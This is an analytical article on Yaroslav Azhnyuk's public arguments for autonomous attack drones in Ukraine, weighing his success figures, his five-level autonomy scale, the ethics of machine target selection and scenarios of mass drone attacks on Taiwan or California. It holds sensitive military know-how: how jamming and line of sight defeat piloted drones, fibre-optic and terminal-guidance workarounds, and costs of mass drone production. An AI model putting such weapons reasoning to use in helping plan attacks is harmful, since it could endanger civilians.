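# Yaroslav Azhnyuk's public arguments on autonomous weapons and the spread of drones

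## Who is Yaroslav Azhnyuk, and what does he mean by an autonomous drone?

Yaroslav Azhnyuk is a Ukrainian technology entrepreneur who runs The Fourth Law, a Kyiv company that makes artificial intelligence and night-vision thermal cameras for military drones, as well as some complete drones. In interviews and speeches he argues that Ukraine needs drones that can carry out missions without a pilot, that cheap drones of this kind could threaten any country's coasts and cities, and that Western governments are preparing too slowly. Most of what he says concerns the FPV (first-person-view) drone, a small, cheap aircraft that a pilot flies using video from its onboard camera and that usually carries an explosive into the target.

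### From pet cameras to weapons

Azhnyuk was born in Kyiv into a family of academics and studied applied mathematics at Kyiv Polytechnic. In 2013 he founded Petcube with Alex Neskin and Andrey Klen. The company has sold about a million cameras that let people watch their pets remotely and toss them treats. He lived in San Francisco from 2014 to 2020 while building it. He gives his fullest account of what came next in a two-hour podcast interview, Latent Space's *The Next War Is Already Here. The West Isn't Ready*. Late on 23 February 2022 he landed in Kyiv and assured a worried taxi driver that nothing would happen. Russia's full-scale invasion began a few hours later, and he drove west for 17 hours.

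Before he went into weapons, Azhnyuk by his own account lobbied members of the US Congress for aid to Ukraine. He also helped to start Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology cluster, and D3, an investment fund whose founders include the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. He knew how to build a technology company, and by 2023 he had concluded that the war would last and that the drone was the first weapon platform in history that an army could improve overnight with a software update.

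Azhnyuk announced The Fourth Law on Facebook in January 2024. Its first product was to be an autonomy module for FPV drones, according to Mezha's *Yaroslav Azhnyuk launches The Fourth Law*. The company's name alludes to a hypothetical addition to Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. Azhnyuk and his Petcube partners also set up Odd Systems, which made thermal cameras. Both firms date from 2023. They merged at the start of December 2026, and Tech.eu's *Fourth Law and Odd Systems merge as Ukraine's defencetech sector scales internationally* (2026) reported the merger on 1 December. The merged company keeps the Fourth Law name and retires the Odd Systems brand, according to Stanislavova's *The Fourth Law and Odd Systems Merge* (2026).

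The business sells cameras and autonomy modules to other drone manufacturers, more than 200 of them by its own count. The Ukrainian government and armed forces buy its finished drones, which are FPV strike drones, bombers, and interceptors that destroy other drones in the air. It is also expanding abroad. *The Fourth Law та Odd Systems об'єдналися в єдину компанію* (2026), an article in the trade magazine Компьютерное Обозрение, describes a semiconductor project headquartered in Eindhoven that aims to quadruple the output of thermal sensors in Europe and double it in the United States within three years. The company also has partnerships with American, Danish and Lithuanian firms.

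Azhnyuk sells what he recommends, so his company stands to gain if Ukraine buys more autonomous drones or if Western governments spend more on sensors, interceptors and autonomy. That doesn't make him wrong, and his work gives him a view of the front that few outside commentators have. But his figures should be attributed to him and presented with figures from other sources where those exist.

### Where his arguments are on record

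The record is mainly interviews and speeches, with few if any signed articles:

- **2025:** an interview for Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian startup says its drones could work on their own*, about new combat footage and the prospect of full autonomy.
- **28 August 2025:** a speech in Lviv on Western unreadiness, the subject of Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s defense tech leader challenges western strategic assumptions*. That report says only that he spoke on a Thursday; the dates of the forum come from ASD Europe's *Joint Ventures, Joint Defence strategic conference* (2025).
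- **March 2026:** IEEE Spectrum's *How autonomous drone warfare is emerging in Ukraine* (2026), in an engineering magazine.
- **April 2026:** the Latent Space interview, which the hosts recorded on 10 April and published in May.
- **29 October 2026:** NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), which includes a visit to a test flight.

Azhnyuk's spoken arguments are looser than written ones would be. He rounds numbers, compares the FPV drone to an iPhone or a hamburger, and gives orders of magnitude where a paper would give a table. He also hedges more than his headlines suggest. He reminded the Latent Space hosts that he is not a professional soldier, and several times answered a leading question by saying that war is more complicated than that.

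### Why a piloted drone fails near its target

An ordinary FPV drone uses one radio link to receive the pilot's commands and another to send back its camera's picture. Jamming, which is radio interference on the frequencies in use, can cut either link, so the pilot can lose control of the drone or the view from its camera. Azhnyuk notes that jamming of the video can begin well before the drone reaches the target area.

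The other problem would remain even without jamming. Radio at these frequencies travels more or less in a straight line, so the pilot's antenna needs a clear line of sight to the drone. This is easy while the drone is high, but it has to descend to reach targets on the ground, and on the way down a wood, a hill or, at long range, the curve of the Earth blocks the signal. The distance at which this happens is the radio horizon. Azhnyuk says the pilot may then lose the picture for the last 20 to 60 metres, when steering matters most.

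A textbook approximation puts the radio horizon over smooth ground at about 4.1 × (√*a* + √*d*) kilometres, where *a* and *d* are the heights of the antenna and the drone in metres. With a 4-metre antenna, the horizon is about 40 kilometres for a drone at 60 metres and about 16 kilometres for one at 4 metres. Azhnyuk says that many hits in Ukraine now happen at 30 to 40 kilometres, and that at such distances the link may start to fail at altitudes of 60 to 100 metres. His figures are consistent with the formula, since real terrain shortens the range.

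One remedy is the fibre-optic drone, which trails a thin cable that carries commands and video. Nobody can jam the cable, and it still works when the drone is behind a hill. But it adds a lot of weight. Azhnyuk puts the spool at about 800 grams and the fibre at roughly a kilogram for every 10 kilometres, so a 20-kilometre flight adds nearly 3 kilograms. The drone therefore has to be bigger, turns more slowly and carries less. He thinks 30 kilometres is probably the practical limit.

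Azhnyuk says fibre also became more expensive, rising from about $4 to $32 a kilometre within a few months in early 2026, because builders of AI data centres were buying the same product from the same Chinese factories. At those prices, 20 kilometres of cable went from $80 to $640. For comparison, the newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor gives $480 as the list price of The Fourth Law's own FPV drone, including the autonomy module.

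Terminal guidance lets a drone finish its flight without a link to the pilot. The pilot flies to within a few hundred metres of the target and locks onto it, then a small onboard computer steers the drone, whether or not any signal still gets through. Many existing systems track a patch of pixels, somewhat as a camera's autofocus does, but the patch may not stay on the vehicle as the picture grows. Azhnyuk told the Kyiv Independent that his company's module, the TFL-1, recognises the vehicle as an object and tracks its outline. The module added about $70 to the cost of a drone in 2025.

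NPR watched the module at work in a field outside Kyiv. A pilot with the call sign Professor steered the drone by hand and selected a car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. A red flash on the monitor confirmed that the drone had locked onto the car. Professor let go of the control stick, and the drone, which carried no explosive, followed the car by itself. "See, Professor is doing nothing, and the drone is doing everything itself," said the head of the test team, who also stressed that humans select the target.

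In 2025, a reporter for the news site WhoWhatWhy saw a similar exercise with an old Lada, in which the operator took back control just before impact and called off the dive. The operator could do this because the link was intact. But terminal guidance is meant for the moments when the link is lost, and the operator can't call off the dive then. In combat, locking onto the target may well be the last human decision, even at this modest level of automation.

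### The five levels

Terminal guidance leaves most of the flight to the pilot, who still has to launch the drone, navigate it perhaps 30 kilometres through jamming, and find a target. Each higher level on Azhnyuk's scale of autonomy automates another of these tasks. He says that he defined the levels himself and that the industry then adopted them.

| Level | What the drone does by itself | What a person still does, if the drone has every level up to this one |
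| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Terminal guidance | Steers the last few hundred metres | Flies the drone there and chooses the target |
| 2. Bombing | Tracks the target and times the drop | Flies out and back and chooses the target |
| 3. Target detection and engagement decision | Finds a target and decides to attack it | Flies the drone to the area |
| 4. Navigation | Finds its way there and back | Launches the drone, recovers it and gives the order |
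| 5. Take-off and landing | Leaves and returns unaided | Gives the order |

Azhnyuk acknowledges that his scale is modeled on the one for self-driving cars, but says the two do not match directly. On the car scale, a higher number means less human supervision. His is closer to a product roadmap, in roughly the order his company plans to build things, and a higher number does not reliably mean a more troubling step. A drone that takes off, crosses the front and returns by itself has the abilities of levels four and five, but it raises few new moral questions if it waits for a person to choose the target.

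The ethical dispute begins at level three. Up to level two, a person has looked at a particular vehicle or man and chosen to attack. At level three, the person has chosen at most a place and a description, and software decides what fits. Level three also covers two abilities, finding targets and deciding to attack them, and a system can have the first without the second. The Fourth Law already sells a module that detects and tracks Shaheds, the long-range attack drones of Iranian design that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. Ukraine's Arms Monitor reports that the module draws a green outline around the Shahed and leaves the pilot to decide when and how to attack. Hardly anyone objects to that. The dispute is about letting software decide to attack, above all when the target is a human being.

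Azhnyuk uses "full autonomy" to mean that a drone carries out every step of a mission itself. He described to Latent Space a soldier who uses a smartphone to mark his own position and the enemy's, then launches the drone. The drone navigates, finds the enemy, drops its bomb, checks the damage and flies home. When one of the hosts suggested that no human decides anything in this process, Azhnyuk disagreed. He said a human makes the decision at the start, like a gunner who fires a shell and cannot control it in flight.

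His everyday usage is much looser. He calls his company a leader in "autonomous drones", but the product he means is mostly the one NPR saw, a level-one drone whose target a pilot picks by hand. Evidence about that drone, such as the success figures he quotes, shows how well terminal guidance works but little about how well a machine would choose targets.

### What is in service now

Level one is already widely used. Ukraine's Arms Monitor reports that The Fourth Law announced the TFL-1 in July 2025 and that more than 30 Ukrainian formations were using it. It also reports that Vyriy Drone, one of the country's biggest FPV manufacturers, began mass-producing drones with terminal guidance that September. At the time of the merger, The Fourth Law gave larger figures of over 70 military units and hundreds of thousands of drones. These include cameras as well as autonomy modules, so they do not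 show how many drones can steer themselves.

Azhnyuk predicted in September 2025 that most frontline drones would have terminal guidance or something like it within six to nine months. His company could not have achieved this alone. He estimates that Ukraine built about 4 million FPV drones in 2025, so the company's hundreds of thousands would be a minority even if every one had the module. The prediction may still have come true, because other firms also make such systems, but the company's numbers aren't enough to confirm it.

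Level two reached the market in 2025 as the TFL-2, a module for bomber drones. The operator marks a target, the module handles the attack run, and the operator takes back control for the flight home.

Accounts of progress on the upper levels vary by source and date. In 2025 Azhnyuk expected "singular demos" of full autonomy by the end of that year. In April 2026 he said that full autonomy was "happening as we speak", and listed target detection and navigation among his company's products. Ukraine's Arms Monitor describes levels three to five as longer-term aims for The Fourth Law and says that fully autonomous drones are not yet widely present at the front. The Washington think tank CSIS similarly concluded in *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that partial autonomy has made real progress, but that full autonomy remains an aspiration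 and human oversight is still critical for engaging a target.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a demonstration comes well before routine use. Azhnyuk himself says that at every level his company found a very wide gap between a prototype and something ready for millions of drones.

Autonomous drones have killed people in at least one test. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) summarises a *New Scientist* report in which another Ukrainian manufacturer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, confirmed that two years earlier ten quadcopters had flown towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and had killed two Russian soldiers. The test was a one-off, and as of June 2026 Ukraine's rules still prohibited fully autonomous targeting at the final stage, which Kokhanovskyy wants to change. The Fourth Law told Ukraine's Arms Monitor that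 AI will make drone pilots' work easier over the next two or three years without replacing them, and may take over certain standardised missions over five to ten years. This forecast was more cautious than its founder's remarks on the podcast.

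## Why does he say Ukraine must field autonomous drones, and does the case hold?

Azhnyuk argues that autonomous drones would let a small army do the work of a much bigger one. He also thinks a country fighting for its existence is morally right to build them fast and deal with most of the side effects later.

### A shortage of people

Azhnyuk's figures give Russia about four times Ukraine's population. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* puts the usual estimate of Russia's advantage in military manpower at about three to one. Ordinary FPV drones don't remove this problem, because each one needs a pilot with a couple of months' training who has to concentrate for perhaps half an hour per flight. Pilots are also targets, and Russia has reportedly formed a unit called Rubicon to hunt them. As Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov told RBC-Ukraine that the aim was to let operators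 work from any city in the country and eventually to make the drones autonomous.

Fibre-optic cable doesn't solve this, because each drone still needs a pilot. Azhnyuk says AI could let one person direct many drones, with or without cable.

Ukrainian officials largely share his view. CSIS found a broad consensus among commanders that machines should replace soldiers in direct combat, though nobody had written it down as a strategy. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Defence Ministry's new AI centre, told AP (2026) that AI is "about our survival".

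Azhnyuk also says that FPV drones cause 70 to 80% of casualties at the front, about the share that artillery used to cause. WhoWhatWhy's report gives a similar figure, 60 to 80%, for drones of every kind, and The Week's *Death from above* gives up to 80%. The share for FPV drones alone is therefore probably lower than he says. This hardly affects his argument, since drones cause most casualties by any of these estimates.

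His case depends partly on how much drones can achieve alone. *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, attributes Ukraine's improved results partly to drones but much more to combining them better with infantry and artillery. Azhnyuk doesn't dispute this. He told the podcast hosts that brigade commanders had taught him how many kinds of forces an operation needs, and that soldiers in dugouts still hold the ground. So autonomy could ease the shortage of pilots, but Ukraine would still be short of infantry.

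### One brigade's results

His main evidence comes from a soldier with the call sign Grom. Azhnyuk told Latent Space that Grom's brigade raised its mission success rate from 20% to 71% with terminal guidance alone. The brigade's kill zone, the strip where a drone will almost certainly destroy any enemy who enters, widened from 3 to 10 kilometres.

Azhnyuk didn't say how many flights these percentages cover or over what period. He also didn't compare the brigade with a similar one that had no modules, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from better pilots, easier targets or weaker jamming. When a host asked what counts as success, he explained that a drone may damage a target, destroy it, or hit it without exploding, but he didn't say which of these the brigade counted.

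How impressive the 71% success rate is depends on which flights it counts. If it counts every launch, failures fell from 80 in every 100 flights to 29, and the module prevented 51 failures in the last few hundred metres of flight. The remaining 29 would have to include every drone that got lost, broke a motor or carried a dud, none of which terminal guidance can fix. This is possible where jammers surround the targets. CSIS describes portable jammers that protect a radius of 200 to 300 metres, which is the stretch that the module flies by itself. If the 71% counts only flights in which the pilot locked onto a target, it is much less impressive.

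His other figures point the same way without quite matching:

- He told the Kyiv Independent in 2025 that preliminary results from one brigade showed hits rising from 20% to 80%. This may or may not be the same brigade.
- In September 2025 he said that the module made strikes two to four times as effective and added 10% to the cost, according to Litnarovych, in *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones—and They’re Already Winning*.
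- A LinkedIn post of his, the subject of dev.ua's *The founder of miltech startup TheFourthLaw said the company's autonomy module increases*, put the gain at two to three times and the extra cost at 10 to 20%.

A rise from 20% to 71% is a factor of about 3.6, near the top of the range he gives, so some units presumably improved much less.

Research by CSIS partly supports his case. Front-line operators told its researchers that missions with small, cheap FPV drones typically succeed only 10 to 15% of the time, or 30 to 50% with highly skilled pilots. CSIS puts success at 70 to 80% with autonomous navigation, including guidance on the final approach. The research relied heavily on interviews with officials and manufacturers, including Azhnyuk, so it isn't a fully independent check. If the numbers are roughly right, weak pilots gain far more from autonomous navigation than good ones do, which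 fits his argument that software can replace scarce skill.

However, Euromaidan Press (2025) reported that Ukraine's AI drones could not reliably hit moving targets. Kate Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, told the Kyiv Independent that she suspects marketing drives much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones.

The wider kill zone is even harder to attribute to the module. Terminal guidance should help at long range, but in February 2025 Ukraine also launched the Drone Line, a programme that brought together five of its best drone units. According to OSW (2025), a Polish research centre, the programme aimed to create a kill zone 10 to 15 kilometres deep. A brigade could have reached 10 kilometres without the module, by using more drones and better reconnaissance.

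Still, terminal guidance looks worth its price even on the least favorable of these numbers. The Vyriy-10 drone costs $448 with the module. If the module accounts for $70 of that, the drone costs about $378 without it, and at a 20% success rate the army spends nearly $1,900 on drones for each success. If the module only doubles the success rate, that cost falls to $1,120. At a 71% success rate, it is about $630.

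### Ten thousand times more effective

Azhnyuk's claims for full autonomy are much bigger. He told NPR that it "can make you 10,000 times more effective", and on the podcast he explained the number as the product of three factors. A hundred times as many people could use the drones, because they wouldn't need pilot training. Missions would succeed ten times as often. Each drone would be ten times as useful, because a bomber can return and fly again, while an ordinary FPV drone destroys itself.

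A simple check, which is not Azhnyuk's, is to count successful missions. This count equals the number of drones, times the flights per drone, times the share of flights that succeed.

Because the success rate can't exceed 100%, it can rise at most fivefold from 20%, and at most by a factor of 1.4 from 71%, the rate he reports for terminal guidance. A tenfold increase is possible only from a starting rate of 10% or less, and from 10% it would require every mission to succeed.

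The formula doesn't include the number of users. Extra users add missions only if drones are lying idle for lack of pilots. Azhnyuk's estimate of 4 million FPV drones in 2025 is about 11,000 a day. If one crew can fly five a day, 2,200 crews are enough to use them all. With a hundred times as many crews, each would get one drone every 20 days. Drones also seem to be scarce, since Ukraine rewards its units with points that they can exchange for more of them, which would be a weak incentive if they had plenty. Autonomy would still let the army fly the same number of drones with fewer and less trained people. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day. This is valuable for a country short of soldiers, but it doesn't multiply the damage by a hundred.

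Drones could conceivably average ten flights each. If the risk of loss is the same on every flight, the average number of flights is one divided by that risk, so an average of ten means a 10% chance of loss per flight. Azhnyuk gave no loss rate. Piloted bombers also return from missions, so part of this gain comes from using a bomber rather than from autonomy.

| Factor | Azhnyuk's figure | Upper limit compared with an unguided drone (20% success) | Upper limit compared with terminal guidance (71% success) |
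| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People able to use the drones | 100 | 1, if drones are the scarce item | 1, if drones are the scarce item |
| Mission success | 10 | 5 | 1.4 |
| Flights per drone | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 10,000 | 50 | 14 |

The table uses his full tenfold figure for reuse and omits any gains from speed or from coordinating many drones, for which he gives no separate figure. A 14-fold gain would still change a war, but it is far below 10,000 and well below the "factor of 100" he mentioned to the Kyiv Independent.

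### The wolf and the race

The moral argument came up when one of the podcast hosts pointed out that the technology would not stay in Ukraine. Azhnyuk accepted that makers have some responsibility for how people use their tools, but he said that working out every consequence in advance is possible only in a mythical world with a single government. He argued that someone who meets a wolf in a forest deals with the wolf first and consults Greenpeace afterwards.

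This argument is hard to fault as a defence of arming Ukraine. Russia invaded, and Azhnyuk says not fighting back would be immoral, citing the killings in Bucha and the abduction of children. But an emergency justifies only what people need to survive it. By his own figures, terminal guidance already delivers most of the possible gain in accuracy while a person still picks the target. He would have to show that Ukraine also needs software to pick the targets, and the wolf analogy doesn't show that. The argument also doesn't cover sales to countries that aren't under attack, regardless of how much those sales spread the technology.

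Ukraine has limited autonomous weapons even during the war. In June 2026, more than four years into the invasion, its rules still barred fully autonomous targeting at the final stage.

Azhnyuk applies similar reasoning to a system that would command a whole battle. He said that if the enemy fields one that works a thousand times faster than your officers, you have to catch up. He also said that safety matters but that thinking about it "should not slow you down", and that a dead person cannot think about ethics.

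Russian developers can reason the same way, and then neither side ever has grounds to stop. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, fears that battlefield incentives will eventually eliminate human targeting. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy also warned at the United Nations in 2026 that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as the following year. Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, warned of losing control over military AI, according to 24 Канал's *Автономність без контролю* (2026). Brovdi is not sceptical of the technology itself. In an earlier interview, covered in The Decoder's *Ukrainian drones could fly autonomously within six months, says drone unit commander*, he described hundreds of AI systems in development and testing.

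Azhnyuk told NPR that such worries are as old as fire and steel. He called his drones "sort of calculators", no more likely to rebel than a warehouse full of artillery shells. This is a fair answer to fears of a robot uprising, but Zelenskyy's warning was about who makes the decisions. That problem arises even with a simple machine if people trust it with the decision to kill.

Safety and speed also conflict less than Azhnyuk suggests. He says himself that autonomous systems are hard to make useful because they must handle so many rare situations correctly. Finding those situations, such as ones in which a drone attacks the wrong vehicle, is part of making the weapon safe, and it is also much of the work of turning a prototype into a weapon an army can rely on.

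### Is a launch order like firing a gun?

Azhnyuk defends full autonomy by comparing it with artillery, where the human decision also comes at the start. The comparison works well for terminal guidance, where the pilot has seen and chosen the target, but less well for a drone that searches for its own. A gunner can't be sure exactly where a shell will land, but he knows where he aimed it, and it arrives within a minute or two. Someone who launches a searching drone knows the area and the kind of target, but not which vehicle or person the software will select, perhaps half an hour later.

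This matters because the law of armed conflict places duties on whoever plans or orders an attack. Distinction requires them to attack only fighters and military objects, not civilians or soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Proportionality requires them to refrain if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Both duties depend on facts that can change while the drone is in the air. CSIS opens its study with a Russian prisoner who said he saw nothing but drones until he surrendered, and a soldier in that position may be able to signal surrender only to a drone.

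Azhnyuk concedes part of this. He told the podcast hosts that virtually no civilians remain near the front line, and that operations among civilians carry "a different level of responsibility". In a small, emptied area, over a short time, a launch order is close to an artillery mission. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who made the drones tested near Bakhmut, said, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." Such a drone hardly needs to distinguish anything if whoever draws the area is certain who is inside it.

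But Ukrainians hold dugouts in the strip for months at a time. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that the software can tell a tank from a human, but that telling a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian, "has not been solved". According to the newspaper, there is no chance that Ukraine will soon let drones choose their own targets deep inside Russia, where they pass over cities.

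Responsibility is also harder to assign when software chooses the target. After a mistaken artillery strike, an investigator can ask what the observer saw and what the officer ordered. With an autonomous drone, the commander may have given a lawful order and the programmer may never have heard of the place. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that existing law governs human decisions and fits these weapons badly, in part because many are black boxes whose behaviour adapts to their surroundings. He wants rules that reach beyond individual intent, and wrote a week before a UN conference in Geneva was due to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. Azhnyuk told NPR that a human ultimately decides how to use a tool. A human does decide to launch the drone, but that doesn't settle who is responsible for the target it selects.

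### Will weapons without AI be immoral?

One host asked what would happen if fog rolled in and the drones attacked the wrong thing. Azhnyuk replied that a mortar can miss by half a kilometre, so drones are already more precise. He said that in five to ten years it will be immoral to use weapons without AI, because those weapons will be more likely to cause unintended harm. He expects the same to be true of driving a car by hand on a public road.

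He may turn out to be right. Software doesn't panic when a shell lands nearby, and a drone that hits the vehicle its pilot chose endangers bystanders less than one that misses and lands nearby. But the comparison with a mortar shows only that a drone is good at reaching its target. Software's ability to pick the right target should be compared with that of a drone pilot, who is watching the video feed.

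The host was worried about what machine-learning engineers call distribution shift. An image recogniser learns from examples and becomes less reliable when the scene differs from them. CSIS lists fog, rain, snow, darkness, decoys and dense cities among the conditions that cause trouble, although it also says AI spots some decoys that fool people. ISW (2025), an American research institute, noted that drones with machine learning still needed people to adapt them to new environments. In a test that the Kyiv Independent watched, light rain blurred the camera of an AI-guided drone and sent it off course for about 20 minutes before it recovered. A drone also has to process hard cases on its onboard computer rather than in a data centre, because autonomy matters most when the link is down.

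The analogy with cars can also count against autonomous drones. Andriy Chulyk, a co-founder of the Ukrainian drone-guidance company Sine Engineering, told the Kyiv Independent that his firm is not pursuing full autonomy because Tesla, after ten years and with colossal resources, had not produced a self-driving car that people could be sure of. Cars also have a safety measure that regulators can check, crashes per mile. The equivalent for drones would be wrongful strikes per mission, with and without a human choosing the target, in similar conditions. Azhnyuk's claim depends on such figures, but he gives none.

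### His forecasts so far

Azhnyuk told the Kyiv Independent that one-off demonstrations of full autonomy would happen by the end of 2025. This was a safe forecast if "full autonomy" is defined loosely, because the Bakhmut test had already happened. His own standard is stricter, requiring a drone to carry out the whole mission and return. In April 2026 he said this was already happening, but he gave no date, unit or number of missions.

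His other forecast was that most front-line drones would have terminal guidance or something like it by mid-June 2026. That would have been a very fast rise from 2024, when, according to CSIS, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it built that year. Use has certainly grown since, and LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) reported in October that it was still growing. But in April 2026 Azhnyuk joked that some 200 Ukrainian companies were trying to solve terminal guidance and that his seemed to be the only one that had, before adding that Eric Schmidt's companies were pretty good too. If so few companies had solved it, it is very unlikely that most front-line drones had guidance that worked well by June.

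Russia has also used AI-guided drones. On 6 July 2026, one heading for propane tanks at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall and exploded before it got there. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksiy Svirin and Roman Karpiy. *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation in which experts described the drone as an experimental AI system. The three may be the first civilians in this war to die in an attack that AI guided from start to finish. Nothing in the account suggests that the software mistook them for soldiers. A piloted drone might also have crashed in the city, so the attack is weak evidence about whether machines choose targets worse than people do. It does show that Azhnyuk is right about the race, and that the technology has already spread beyond the emptied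 front, where his moral case is strongest.

Routine use still looks some way off. A developer for Ukraine's National Guard said in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that both sides had the capability but did not use it widely, and expected adoption to increase within 18 months. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, predicted in 2025 that by 2027 humans would be partly or fully removed from decisions about which targets to attack. Tsvok was more cautious, telling AP in April 2026 that full integration of AI across the battlefield could still be several years away.

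## How does he think cheap drones will threaten Western cities, and how likely is it?

Azhnyuk's warnings to the West are mostly about states, above all China. He barely mentions terrorists or criminals, though other people who worry about cheap drones often do. The two dangers need separate treatment because a hostile state could afford an enormous attack but would have a great deal to lose, while terrorists can afford only a few drones but may not have anything to lose.

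### Millions of drones off the coast

He described his main scenario to Latent Space after a host asked about a war between the United States and China. He said Ukraine made 4 million FPV drones in 2025 and China could make 4 billion. For slightly more money, he said, China could build fixed-wing drones that fly 200 to 300 kilometres inland. It could make them fully autonomous, load them onto tens of thousands of robot submarines or onto ordinary cargo ships, and appear with millions of them off any coast, "be it Taiwan or be it California".

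Azhnyuk thinks a warning would not help much. Because the drones are so simple, tens of thousands of factories could be making them, which would be too many to bomb even if the FBI director phoned the president in time. In the extreme case, he said, the side with more manufacturing capacity wins.

### Could China make 4 billion?

Azhnyuk didn't explain how he arrived at 4 billion drones. The figure is a thousand times Ukraine's output, and he may have meant only "vastly more". At the $400 to $500 per drone he quotes elsewhere in the interview, 4 billion drones would cost $1.6 to $2 trillion. That is 8 to 10% of China's annual GDP of roughly $20 trillion, and six to eight times its official 2025 defence budget of about $250 billion.

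Ukraine spends far less on its own drones. At the same prices, four million of them come to $1.6 to $2 billion, or about 1% of its GDP of some $200 billion. If China put the same share of its economy into FPV drones, it would get about 400 million, a tenth of Azhnyuk's figure. Chinese factories could probably build them more cheaply, since they already make many of the parts in Ukraine's drones, but they would have to cut the price by about 90% to make 4 billion for the same share of GDP.

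The 4 billion figure is probably wrong, but his coastal scenario needs only millions of drones. If each winged drone cost $5,000, ten times as much as an FPV drone, a million would cost $5 billion, about 2% of that defence budget. China could pay for the drones, but getting them to California would be harder.

### Could they arrive unnoticed?

States have hidden small numbers of drones inside enemy territory. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine released 117 drones from trucks near Russian airbases and damaged or destroyed a large number of aircraft. That same month, Israel used drones it had smuggled into Iran. But Spiderweb took about a year and a half to prepare, and a million drones is more than 8,000 times as many. People at every factory and port, and in every crew involved, would have to keep the secret.

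The submarines would be even harder to hide. All the world's navies have roughly 500, so building tens of thousands would be unprecedented, even if they were small and uncrewed. Cargo ships are better cover because so many already cross the Pacific. But there are far fewer suitable ships than possible drone factories, and a navy with a few days' warning could stop many of them far from the coast. Azhnyuk's argument that warning is useless works for the factories but much less well for the ships.

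He also assumes full autonomy, but Euromaidan Press concluded from more than a dozen interviews that no complete weapon has it yet. This only partly weakens his argument, because buildings and ports don't move, and a drone attacking them needs to navigate but doesn't need to tell a soldier from a civilian. Shaheds already fly to fixed targets in large numbers. In *Address by the President of Ukraine, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, to the Parliament*, a speech given in London, Zelenskyy (2026) said that Russia launched 430 drones and 68 missiles at Ukraine on the night of 14 March 2026. He said that Ukraine shot down most of them and that it usually stops 87 to 90%. If a defender stopped 90% of a million drones, 100,000 would still get through.

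Drones with the range he describes could reach Taiwan from Chinese soil, because the Taiwan Strait is less than 200 kilometres wide for much of its length. Unlike an attack on California, an attack on Taiwan wouldn't require submarines, disguised ships or a secret ocean crossing.

### Why would China do it?

The host explicitly set nuclear weapons aside when he asked whether China was now the world's strongest conventional military power, but the United States could use them to respond to a real attack on California. China would be the obvious attacker, because hardly any other country could make so many drones.

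Azhnyuk told the hosts that nuclear weapons seem to be the only credible deterrent. He expects more countries to seek them, because Ukraine gave up its arsenal in the 1990s in return for assurances that didn't protect it. If he is right, California is one of the safest coastlines he could have chosen as an example, because the United States has nuclear weapons. Taiwan has none, and the United States has long avoided saying whether it would fight for the island.

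He didn't suggest a motive for attacking California either. He said that Russia came to kill Ukrainians and take their land, and that relations between China and the United States, thank God, are not like that. When a host replied that relations between China and Taiwan might be, he said, "Hopefully not." He still argues for preparing, because he thinks weakness provokes conflict.

He was also cautious about the military comparison. He pointed out that nobody has seen Chinese drones or forces in action, and that aircraft carriers, long-range missiles, electronic warfare and satellites would all still matter in a war between the two countries. On whether China is now the strongest conventional power, he said only that "we cannot count it out".

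Later in the interview he undercut his own rule that the bigger manufacturer wins. He said Russia has not defeated Ukraine and the United States did not get a full victory over Iran, so a weaker producer can hold out. How much suffering each society will bear also matters. He also estimates that Russia built about 20% fewer FPV drones than Ukraine in 2025, despite having a much larger economy. A host objected that Ukraine and Iran had both relied on Chinese parts, which a country at war with China would lose. Azhnyuk answered that Ukraine had used few Chinese parts in the first six to twelve months of the invasion.

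A surprise attack on California with millions of drones is therefore very unlikely, but a mass drone attack on Taiwan as part of a wider war is a serious possibility. The likelihood of an attack on Taiwan depends much more on whether China decides to invade than on what drones cost.

### Smaller attacks by states

Europe has already had a much milder version of the problem. About 20 Russian drones, many of them cheap decoys, entered Poland on the night of 9 to 10 September 2025, and NATO aircraft shot some of them down. Drones of this kind follow a preset route and don't choose targets.

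Later that month, drone sightings closed Copenhagen's airport for about four hours, and in early October they closed Munich's twice. Denmark's prime minister said she could not rule out Russia, but the authorities named no culprit at the time, and investigators never confirmed some of the other sightings that autumn. None of these incidents showed any sign of autonomy beyond ordinary navigation, and an intruder doesn't need more than that to close an airport. Nuclear deterrence doesn't help against intrusions this small and easy to deny.

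Launching from ships is realistic at this scale too. Zelenskyy told the British parliament that several countries already do it, and that nobody should be surprised if drones took off from the shadow fleet, the tankers that carry Russian oil despite sanctions. Ukraine has almost no navy, but in late November 2026 it confirmed that its naval drones had sunk Russian vessels from Libya to Finland, according to Pope (2026), in *Will Ukraine's drone lords seize power?*. Those attacks were on ships, so they are weak evidence of the danger to cities, but they support Azhnyuk's general point about distance better than his scenario does.

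### Terrorists and criminals

In the Latent Space interview, Azhnyuk mentioned this kind of attack on a peaceful city only in an aside about lasers, and he treated it as the easy case for defenders. He said a $3 million laser might be no use against thousands of FPV drones at the front but could guard a stadium where "some random dudes" launch a couple of drones. He worried that a drone shot down over a crowd might land on somebody's head, and he thought a net might be better.

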